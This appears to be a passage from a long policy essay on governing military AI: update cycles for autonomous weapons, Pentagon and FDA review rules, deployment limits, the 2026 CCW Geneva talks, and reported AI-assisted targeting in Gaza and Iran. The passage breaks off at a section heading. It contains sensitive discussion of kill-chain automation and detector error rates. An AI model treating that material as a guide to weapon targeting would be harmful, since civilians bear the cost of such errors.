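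The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers conversions of this kind. It requires senior approval for an autonomous weapon that began as a non-autonomous one, or that has both modes, unless an exemption applies. But the directive also requires the department to show, before fielding a weapon, that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, because troops would be stuck with the faults of a weapon that nobody could change, but it also means that the army can easily turn every approved weapon into something else.

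### How fast armies update

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The Department of War (2026) wants the latest commercial models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. This power could extend to Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, although the directive reserves waivers to the deputy secretary.

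Commercial developers sometimes release models at about that pace. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days later. A force that took the full 30 days to install GPT-5.1 would have finished the day after GPT-5.2 came out.

Much of this concerns office work, since the department plans to give AI models to all three million of its staff. But one of the strategy's seven priority projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, up to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. These are goals, and the strategy gives no figures for how fast the department updates its systems now.

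Later orders have the same aim. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. If AI helps write the code, new versions will be ready sooner, and the review is more likely to be what delays them. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth also moved in November to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding weapons against drones.

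The White House memorandum of June 2026 restricts updates made by companies. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should stop a supplier from quietly replacing a model, but it does not restrict changes the forces make themselves.

Ukraine's drone makers update their software because the enemy forces them to. In interviews they describe changing it every few weeks or even every few days, but they seldom give dates, which would tell Russian jamming units how long each version lasts. Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite signals, gives a better measure of the pressure to update. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the shell hit its targets 70 per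 cent of the time when Ukraine first fired it, but 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

### A 90-day review and a 30-day update

Suppose a review takes 90 days and the developer releases a new version every 30 days. If the review of version 1 starts on the day of its release, the reviewers approve it on the day version 4 comes out.

With enough staff to review three versions at once, the ministry can approve one every 30 days from then on. Each version is still 90 days old when the troops get it, and 120 days old when the next one replaces it. A single team that always takes the newest version will approve version 4 on day 180, when the version the troops are using is 180 days old. If the team reviews every version in order, it will have approved only four of the developer's thirteen versions by day 360.

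If *R* is the length of a review and *T* the time between versions, the force is at least *R*/*T* versions behind. Hiring more reviewers prevents a queue from forming, but only shorter reviews or less frequent updates can reduce that number.

During a 90-day review, the force therefore has to run either the old software or the unreviewed update, and neither is always safer. If it waits for the review, a detector that mistakes tractors for tanks will keep doing so for three months after the developer has corrected it. But the correction may introduce a worse error, which the review might catch. If Excalibur's makers had finished a fix in the week its accuracy fell to 6 per cent, a 90-day review would have delayed its use by three months.

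### Which changes need a new review

Reviewing every change is the simplest rule because nobody has to argue about which changes matter. But a developer who has to wait 90 days to correct one line of code will probably save up corrections and submit them together, which makes each version harder to review.

Automated tests could make this rule practical. If a computer can run the whole set in an afternoon, *R* falls well below *T* and the delay almost disappears. The directive requires automated tools, wherever feasible, for testing later changes. But such tests mostly check for problems that someone has already thought of, and a retrained model may have a new fault that none of them covers.

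The directive itself requires new senior approvals for a modified weapon if its algorithms or other approved conditions "substantially differ" from before, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Smaller changes still require testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features.

For those tests, the directive uses operating states, such as searching, tracking or attacking. A table called the state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. In the piloted drone, tracking leads to attack only after the pilot's tap. An update that removes the tap changes the matrix, and under the directive this may require retesting the whole system. This is a good way to detect the most dangerous kind of update, because the change appears in the matrix even if it takes only a few lines of code.

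Retraining is harder to classify. It changes the weights and may leave the matrix with the same states in the same order, even though the drone now recognises different objects as tanks. Its overall error rate may not change either. A detector that used to mistake 1 in 100 lorries for tanks and now mistakes 1 in 100 ambulances for them may get the same score in a test that counts all vehicles together. An operator can also lower the reporting threshold without changing the algorithm, and the directive does not list settings separately.

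Small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a review. Suppose a ministry requires a new review when the rate of false alarms rises by more than 2 percentage points, and each monthly update adds half a point. If officials compare each version with the one before, they will never order a review, though the rate will rise by 6 points in a year. If they compare it with the version they approved, the fifth update will trigger one. The directive uses the approved weapon as the baseline, which is better, but someone has to keep a copy of the approved version and run it and each new version through the same tests.

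It is hard to know how strictly officials interpret "substantially". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive, including to specific weapons. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth what safeguards would accompany a revision that shortened testing or sped up fielding. Raising the threshold would do both without removing any tests from the directive's text.

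### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the same problem with software that reads scans or monitors patients. A hospital wants the improved version, but a change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new application. In 2022 Congress gave the agency express power to approve a range of future changes together with the device itself, in a document called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain:

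- a description of each planned change, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient;
- a protocol for making and testing the change, with the pass mark fixed beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests deal with the risks.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version, keeps these parts. The agency has also proposed such plans for medical devices generally in a draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*.

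When a manufacturer wants to update a device, it first checks whether the plan describes the change. It then makes the change, runs the agreed tests and, if the new version passes, records the result and releases it without asking the FDA again. If the plan doesn't cover the change, or the new version fails, the manufacturer will probably need to submit a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having the device classed as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

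The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and every change must stay within the device's intended use. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. Software may update itself, or update differently in different hospitals, but the FDA suggests clear boundaries for automatic changes. To guard against gradual drift, the law requires a company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an earlier one to use the version of that earlier device from before any changes under its plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the modified version.

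An army could write a similar plan for its tank detector. The plan might permit retraining on new pictures of vehicles already on the target list, provided that, on pictures the developers have never seen, the new version recognises at least 95% of tanks and mistakes at most 1% of other vehicles for tanks. It would exclude new kinds of target, new terrain and any change in who selects the target. Reviewers would spend their 90 days on the plan only once. If the agreed tests then took three days, troops would get each new version three days after it was finished.

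Such a plan would work less well in war because an enemy, unlike a patient, changes its appearance to avoid detection. The pass mark for next month's detector would be based on last month's camouflage, and a new kind of camouflage might require a change that the plan does not cover. The army would then face the 90-day delay again, when it was most tempted to waive the review.

Hospitals can also find out when software was wrong, for instance from a biopsy. Soldiers often cannot examine what they hit, so an army may keep retraining a detector on the detector's own uncorrected mistakes. The FDA also recommends publishing summaries of the planned changes and the tests, and telling users what has changed. A defence ministry could tell its own operators, but a public summary would help an enemy look for weaknesses.

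Finally, the FDA is separate from the manufacturer and can enforce a plan against it. A defence ministry that approves its own plan can also excuse itself from following it. Another state would have to trust that the plan existed and that the army was following it. Advance approval is therefore a good solution to the delay within one country, but it gives a foreign government little to rely on in a treaty.

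### Limits that do not depend on the version

Deployment rules can avoid the problem by limiting something that a software update cannot change. New START, for example, counted warheads on missiles, and its ceilings did not depend on the guidance software. The table shows whether an update could change what each possible limit on military AI covers.

| Limit | What holds it in place | Can an update remove it? | What it leaves uncovered |
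|---|---|---|---|
| Number of drones or vehicles | The number in existence | No | How many operate at once, and how they select targets |
| Zone set by distance | Fuel or battery | No, apart from small gains in range | Mistakes inside the zone |
| Zone set by software | A map and a setting | Yes | Everything, once someone removes it |
| Duration set by a battery | The battery | No, apart from small savings of power | Attacks before it runs out |
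| Munitions carried | Racks and weight | No | Reloading, and large numbers of single-use drones |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | A political promise | Not the promise itself | Warnings and advice on which people decide |

A limit on the number of weapons still applies after an update, but the update can increase the force those weapons can deliver. Suppose an army has 200 drones, each of which carries two munitions and can make three flights a day. If the army has 40 pilots, who can each manage only three flights a day, it can make at most 40 × 3 × 2 = 240 attacks a day. After an update lets the drones fly and attack without pilots, it can make 200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200, although the treaty's inspectors would still count 200 drones. Limits on numbers also work better for large aircraft than for drones that fit in a rucksack, which are easy to hide and quick to replace.

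How well a zone works depends on what enforces it. A drone that can fly 30 kilometres cannot reach a border 100 kilometres away, whatever software it runs, though soldiers can drive it closer. Many civilian drones instead rely on a geofence, software that keeps them out of areas marked on a digital map. In January 2025 the Chinese manufacturer DJI announced that it was replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss. It made the change by updating the flight app, without changing the drones themselves.

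Even a reliable zone does not prevent mistakes inside it. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery, deployed to defend against missiles, shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The battery was where it was supposed to be, but its computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's operators fired with very little time to decide.

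The 1996 rules on remotely delivered anti-personnel mines are a precedent for limits on duration. They require at least 90 per cent of the mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup, such as a battery that runs down, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A battery can also limit how long a drone circles, and is more reliable than a software timer, which an update can remove. But limiting flight time may not limit the number of attacks, because a drone can use all its munitions within an hour.

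Munitions may be the most useful thing to limit, because doing so caps the harm that any version of the system can do. For example, only 16 per cent of the tank detector's reports are correct in a town. If a drone carries two missiles and fires them at the first two vehicles it reports, it will hit fewer than two civilian vehicles on average, instead of about 50. The attack would still be reckless, but people would have a chance to notice the mistake before the drone flies again. The limit has much less effect on single-use drones, because an army can launch fifty of them at once.

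None of these physical limits applies to a decision-support system, which has no range, battery or munitions. The model may run in a data centre on another continent and rank targets for artillery that a treaty already permits. A government could limit how many officers have access to it, but access is another setting, and other governments would struggle to notice a change. Deployment limits therefore suit armed machines much better than software that advises commanders.

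### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a limit that applies to a decision instead of a machine. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called this the first such statement by the two countries. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point.

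The promise concerns use, but it also restricts deployment, since a government that keeps it cannot field a system with authority to launch nuclear weapons by itself. It applies equally to old programs and new models, so the two governments don't have to agree on what counts as a significant update. They also don't have to reveal how their command systems work, which probably made the statement easier to accept but means that neither can check whether the other is keeping its word. The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, so it belongs to the informal part of Held's definition.

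The Lima sentence does not define human control, and an officer who approves a computer's recommendation within a minute might satisfy it. It also covers only the decision itself, whereas in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. On other military AI, the two leaders stressed the need for prudent and responsible development, which sets no particular limit on conventional weapons.

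Information can be wrong even when people keep full control. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and its screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert. They could do this because the satellites and radars did not depend on the faulty computer data. Under the Lima statement, a government may update its warning software every month and check the warnings with the same model that produced them.

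## Use: the law of attack, the Geneva talks and targeting software

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, is like the Lima promise in that it restricts what people decide, whatever machine they use. A soldier may not aim at civilians, whether with a rifle, a missile or a newly retrained AI model. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the law's basic principles cover every kind of weapon, including future ones.

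Rules on use therefore look more durable than rules on acquisition or deployment, since neither copying a model nor updating it changes what a commander may lawfully attack. The Geneva Protocol had been in force for ten years when German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, and it did not need amending to cover the new agent. Even governments that oppose new rules for autonomous weapons accept the existing ones. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that existing law applies in full to weapons that use AI.

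### One attack on a country road

Suppose enemy tanks are moving at night along a road that farmers also use. A commander has a small drone that circles over the road, searches for tanks and dives onto the first vehicle it classifies as one, without further human action. Its detector recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. Additional Protocol I sets out the commander's duties. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but they accept its basic rules as customary law, which binds every state.

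Under the rule of distinction, the commander may attack only military objectives. A tank is one by its nature, and a farmer's car is not. Let *a* be the number of tanks the aircraft passes over in an hour, *c* the number of other vehicles, *s* and *f* the shares of each that the detector reports as tanks, and *t* the hours it can fly. It then reports something *k* = *s* × *a* + *f* × *c* times an hour on average. If vehicles turn up at random, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is

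(*f* × *c* / *k*) × (1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ)

The first part is the share of attacks that are mistakes, and the second is the chance that the aircraft attacks anything before its battery runs out. If the aircraft comes across 2 tanks and 20 other vehicles an hour, a one-hour flight has an 8 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. If the tanks have already left, the chance rises to 18 per cent, because there is no tank to attack first and end the search. A 15-minute flight cuts these chances to about 4 and 5 per cent, so a time limit helps most when the commander's intelligence is wrong.

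The commander must therefore be able to foresee whether the tanks are still there, how much traffic the road carries and how the detector performs at night. They must also be able to limit how long the aircraft flies, over what area, and what it may attack. Additional Protocol I treats an attack as indiscriminate if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Even if the detector's average score is good, a commander who knows none of these facts cannot tell whether the attack is lawful.

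The law sets no maximum error rate, and human gunners also hit the wrong vehicle. Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and in some conditions they may. If a tired gunner mistakes 3 in 100 cars for tanks in the dark, the detector is safer on this road. But that comparison requires error rates for both in the same conditions, and armies seldom publish either.

Proportionality concerns harm to civilians near a real target. The commander must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose one of the tanks stops beside a farmhouse where a family is asleep. The detector has been trained to find tanks, not houses. The commander can load a map that forbids attacks within 100 metres of any building, but the military value of destroying a tank also depends on what it is doing. Destroying a tank on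 its way to attack a village justifies more risk to civilians than destroying one that has broken down and lost its crew. The detector gives both tanks the same score, so the commander has to weigh the advantage before launch for every place where the aircraft might find a tank.

The rule of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. An operator with a video link can call the aircraft off unless the enemy jams the link. One of the main reasons for buying an autonomous weapon is that it can keep operating when jammed. The commander could argue that recalling it was not feasible, but they also chose a weapon that they could not recall, and they could have reduced some of the risk by limiting its flight time or the area it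 covered.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines. Its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

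According to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A United Nations transcript shows that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put some understandings of this paragraph on record a few hours before the adoption. Under these understandings, a system's capabilities determine whether it is covered, regardless of what its designers meant it for. On that reading, a drone with both a piloted and an autonomous mode is covered even if its makers intended it mainly for pilots. A drone that needs an update before it can choose targets is covered only once it has the update.

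The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which resembles the wording that causes trouble in the Pentagon's directive. It means a group that the people planning the attack have selected themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category, such as any tank in a valley, and the weapon selects among its members, the weapon counts as autonomous. This explanation is clearer than the directive, though it does not cover the case where the formation scatters before the drones arrive.

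Aurel Sari notes in EJIL:Talk! that it is also unclear which components count as part of an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station that supplies a missile battery with useful but unnecessary data. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser, although the chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. In a network where any sensor may pass a target to any weapon, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute, and might then need a weapons review.

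The table shows which stages the agreed text reaches.

| Subject | In the text? | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons | Yes | Use |
| Control and human judgement, with some measures to secure them | Yes | Use |
| Measures against risks such as bias | Yes | Development to use |
| Legal review of weapons, as each state's obligations require | Yes | Mainly acquisition |
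| New legal review after a modification | No | Deployment |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | No | All stages |
| Manufacture | No | Acquisition |
| Transfer to other states or groups | No | Acquisition |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | No | Development and use |

The text is strongest on use. A draft paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things, was dropped on 3 September. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript of 3 September). Another delegation had asked whether the paragraph was meant to work like the total bans on weapons of mass destruction. Austria and Brazil regretted losing it, and Armenia wanted language on transfers and on weapons that end up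 with the wrong owner.

On the last day, according to a Washington Post account summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats revised the document for almost 15 hours, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked campaigners to leave. They made further cuts, removing the words "predictable" and "reliable", a reference to ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

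The July draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The final text dropped this prohibition, as Brazil complained in September. Of the deletions, this one matters most to the commander on the country road. In the chair's summary, the remaining requirement is the weaker one that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. The deletion removed the sentence that would have explained how the older rule against indiscriminate attacks applies to a learned system. It did not legalise anything, because that rule still binds commanders, as Panama pointed out.

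Rules on updates are also missing, which is a large gap. Ireland and Norway regretted that there are no rules on reviewing modified systems or on who must authorise a change to a weapon's mission or targets. France and the United States both named legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects that still need work.

The report isn't binding. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that "must" in the text reflects only duties a state already has. It added that control and human judgement do not mean constant direct control of a weapon at every phase. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that the report does not reflect all the experts' progress, but judges it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

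### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the report. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed that week, from the pro-treaty side. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disagreement, around all the proposal's operative parts. During Friday night the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

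The conference agreed early on Saturday, 21 November, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that a group of experts will present its results in 2028 and that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The instrument could be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a mixture of both.

This is a small step forward from the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to produce an instrument, not just its elements. But the work still depends on consensus, so the states that had the word "negotiate" removed in November can also have "must" removed in 2028.

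### The positions behind the wording

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate told the September meeting that human control over these weapons matters, but that each state should decide what form that control takes, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. In November, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The talks continued informally to get round its veto.

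The United States is more interested in the details. In September its delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement. The delegate also asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings each year, subgroups on particular legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. In November, according to Stanciuc, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. The United States has a fair point that some questions need expert work, since a substantial modification, for example, is hard to define. But five years is a long time for software that gets a new version every 30 days, since it would go through about 60 versions before the talks ended.

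In September, China's delegate said little more than that China supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and a next mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention from start to finish, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few armies want a weapon with all those features, so a ban limited to such weapons would restrict China very little.

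The European states are divided. Austria and Ireland wanted a mandate to negotiate a new protocol, and Norway wanted one that could combine binding rules with practical guidelines. France was willing to negotiate but said it would accept any mandate that could win consensus. In November it suggested a hybrid document, while Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol. In September, Britain called for a way forward with broad support. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and Israel resisted binding rules in November.

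Support for negotiations has grown. In September 2025, Brazil delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties and three observers, including France, Germany and Pakistan. A year later, Brazil made a similar statement for 47 states, Algeria made one for the African parties, and more than 70 states supported using the experts' text as a basis for negotiations. According to the Guardian's report on the November conference, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a treaty within one year. Several of them softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

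The Red Cross committee (ICRC) wants a protocol stricter than anything the experts agreed on. In August it proposed two additions in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

- a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that a person's presence sets off, or whose target profile represents people;
- a restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

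The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that such weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The second proposal deals with objects whose legal status changes. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops and becomes a civilian object again when they get off. A tank's status is less likely to change, so a strike on it that comes an hour late is much less likely to hit something the law protects.

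These limits would make the commander's task on the country road easier by reducing what he or she has to foresee, but they would not prevent the detector from mistaking a farmer's car for a tank. The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. If armies followed that rule, somebody would have to find out how often the detector makes that mistake.

Singapore's delegate made the main argument against moving quickly, saying that a binding treaty would be the gold standard but would hardly be effective without the states that can build these weapons. Shaw's view of international order leads to the same conclusion. Løvold replies that treaty supporters should now negotiate outside the CCW. Supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty did this after the CCW only restricted mines in 1996, and they had their own treaty the next year, though the United States, Russia and China have never joined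 it. South Africa also wants negotiations, but it warned in September against moving them outside the convention because splitting the discussion would deepen the divisions.

The choice is harder for autonomous weapons than it was for mines, because a government that gives up autonomous targeting may never know whether its neighbour has done the same, whereas it can see whether a neighbour has laid mines. A treaty without the main developers would still bind its members and might make other armies more cautious, but it would have little direct effect on the countries with the most advanced systems.

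### Software that leaves a person in charge

The Geneva text covers weapons that attack without human intervention. It doesn't cover a decision-support system as long as a person approves each target, even if that person approves every target the system proposes. The requirement that people review AI-identified targets came closest to addressing this problem, but it was among the provisions deleted on the last day. SIPRI (2025) had already warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI.

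The best-known allegations concern Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in +972 Magazine and Local Call with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants by comparing their data with that of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Officers knew from a sample check that about 10 percent of these identifications were wrong. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and often struck targets at home at night.

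The army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently under international law and that officers assess proportionality case by case.

Nobody can confirm the figures, because outsiders have not been able to examine the database and the officers remained anonymous. The two accounts agree that a system of that name existed and that officers consulted it, but differ on how much checking followed. Compliance with the rule of precaution depends on that checking.

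At 20 seconds per person, checking a list of 37,000 people would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour per person, it would take 18,500 hours, which 50 officers could finish in a little over six weeks. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so it would have needed less time than this. If the officers' account is right, the army could have checked targets much more carefully while still using the software. Checking only that a target is male catches an error only when the software has marked a woman.

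The clearest official confirmation of AI use in the wars of 2025 and 2026 came from the United States. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that Maven, running with Anthropic's Claude model, had proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the region, confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools", which he said did in seconds what had taken hours or even days. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

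A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each because many people work in parallel and planners had probably studied many of the targets for years. Old plans can rely on outdated information, however. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards base, and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces responsible and traced the strike to outdated intelligence about the site. The reporting did not establish that AI had proposed the target, but software that ranks targets faster does not update the intelligence about them.

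The best-documented use of AI in Ukraine is narrower. A pilot picks the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington research group, reported in March 2025 that this software had raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. So neither the most common use of AI in Ukraine nor the American use in Iran clearly falls within the definition that the Geneva experts spent three years on.

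### How far people defer to the machine

A person who approves every target protects civilians only if that person sometimes disagrees with the software. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's autonomy directive, and Lauren Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Their study appeared in 2024. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or from an AI system, which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still being tested. Participants could then change their answers.

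People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People also paid more attention to advice when the task was hard or when the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. A one-day course on a new system might therefore move army officers from mistrust to excessive trust.

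Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, found much stronger deference later in 2024. Their participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say from memory whether one of them was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their decisions in about 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Overall accuracy fell from about 70 per cent for their first answers to about half for their final ones.

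Neither experiment used officers on duty, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Participants in Merced could check the robot's answer only against a fading memory, whereas an intelligence officer can replay the footage. A trained officer with time to do that would probably defer less than the participants did, but one with only 20 seconds is in a position closer to theirs.

The Merced result also weakens the case for making officers record their own judgement before they see the software's, because the participants did that and still changed their answers. A better safeguard might be to mix known mistakes into the software's recommendations and measure how many an officer catches. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the officer rejects 30 of those, the officer approves the other 70. An army can measure that number, but a rule that only requires human approval gives it no reason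 to.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the army uses the tank detector as a decision-support system, and it reports an ambulance as a tank. The developer had trained it on very few pictures of ambulances. The ministry had approved it for open country, but the commander used it on the edge of a town. An operator had lowered the reporting threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 to avoid missing tanks, and an officer approved the strike after a short look. All five contributed to the mistake, and any of them can blame the others.

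Criminal law deals poorly with this. War crimes normally require intent or knowledge, and none of these people meant to hit an ambulance. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but software isn't a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Convicting the developer would be harder still, because a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew it was helping someone commit a crime. The army can discipline the officer for carelessness, which may be unfair if it trained that officer to approve a target every 20 seconds.

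Records can settle some of the argument. If the ambulance was logged at 0.75, it would not have appeared on the list at the approved threshold, and the operator's change caused the report. If it was logged at 0.95, lowering the threshold made no difference, and investigators should look at the training data and the decision to use the detector near a town. They can tell these cases apart only if the system stored the score, the threshold and the model version, and if no update has since overwritten that version. Mexico wanted stronger provisions on traceability in the September report. These would have imposed little burden, and without such records even an honest inquiry may be unable to tell the developer's error from the operator's.

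Good records do not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for the error. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The navy's inquiry found that the equipment had worked and blamed human error under stress. The captain kept his command. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built the system, but an American appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

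The payment illustrates the best argument for relying on rules about use. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever person or program made the mistake, so another government can demand compensation without first working out who lowered a threshold. The September report supports this by affirming that accountability for decisions involving autonomous weapons cannot pass to a machine. But the Iranian families waited almost eight years, and they had a state that could take the case to the International Court of Justice. People in Gaza or in a civil war usually have no comparable way to make a claim.

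Rules on use also depend on earlier stages, because only testers can tell the commander on the country road how often the detector mistakes cars for tanks at night. Strictly, a commander who can't foresee the effects must not launch. Rules on use might be enough if every commander followed this, but one who is losing a battle will be tempted to assume that the detector works.

Enforcing a use rule also requires evidence that someone has broken it. After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, investigators could match the chemical traces to Syria's stockpile. After a missile strike, they can often identify the missile, and sometimes the unit that fired it, and show that it hit an ambulance. But the crater looks the same whether an officer studied the target for an hour, approved it in 20 seconds or never saw it. Rules about whom an army may attack can therefore be enforced much as before. Enforcing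 a rule about how much human judgement an attack requires, however, depends on records that the attacking army keeps and can refuse to show.

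## Supplier contracts: limits on use written into the purchase

When an army rents a model that runs on the supplier's computers, each request passes through those computers, so the supplier may be able to log or refuse it. Some companies have used this position to limit what armed forces may do with their models. In 2026, two such limits led to a legal fight between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

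### What a seller of software still controls

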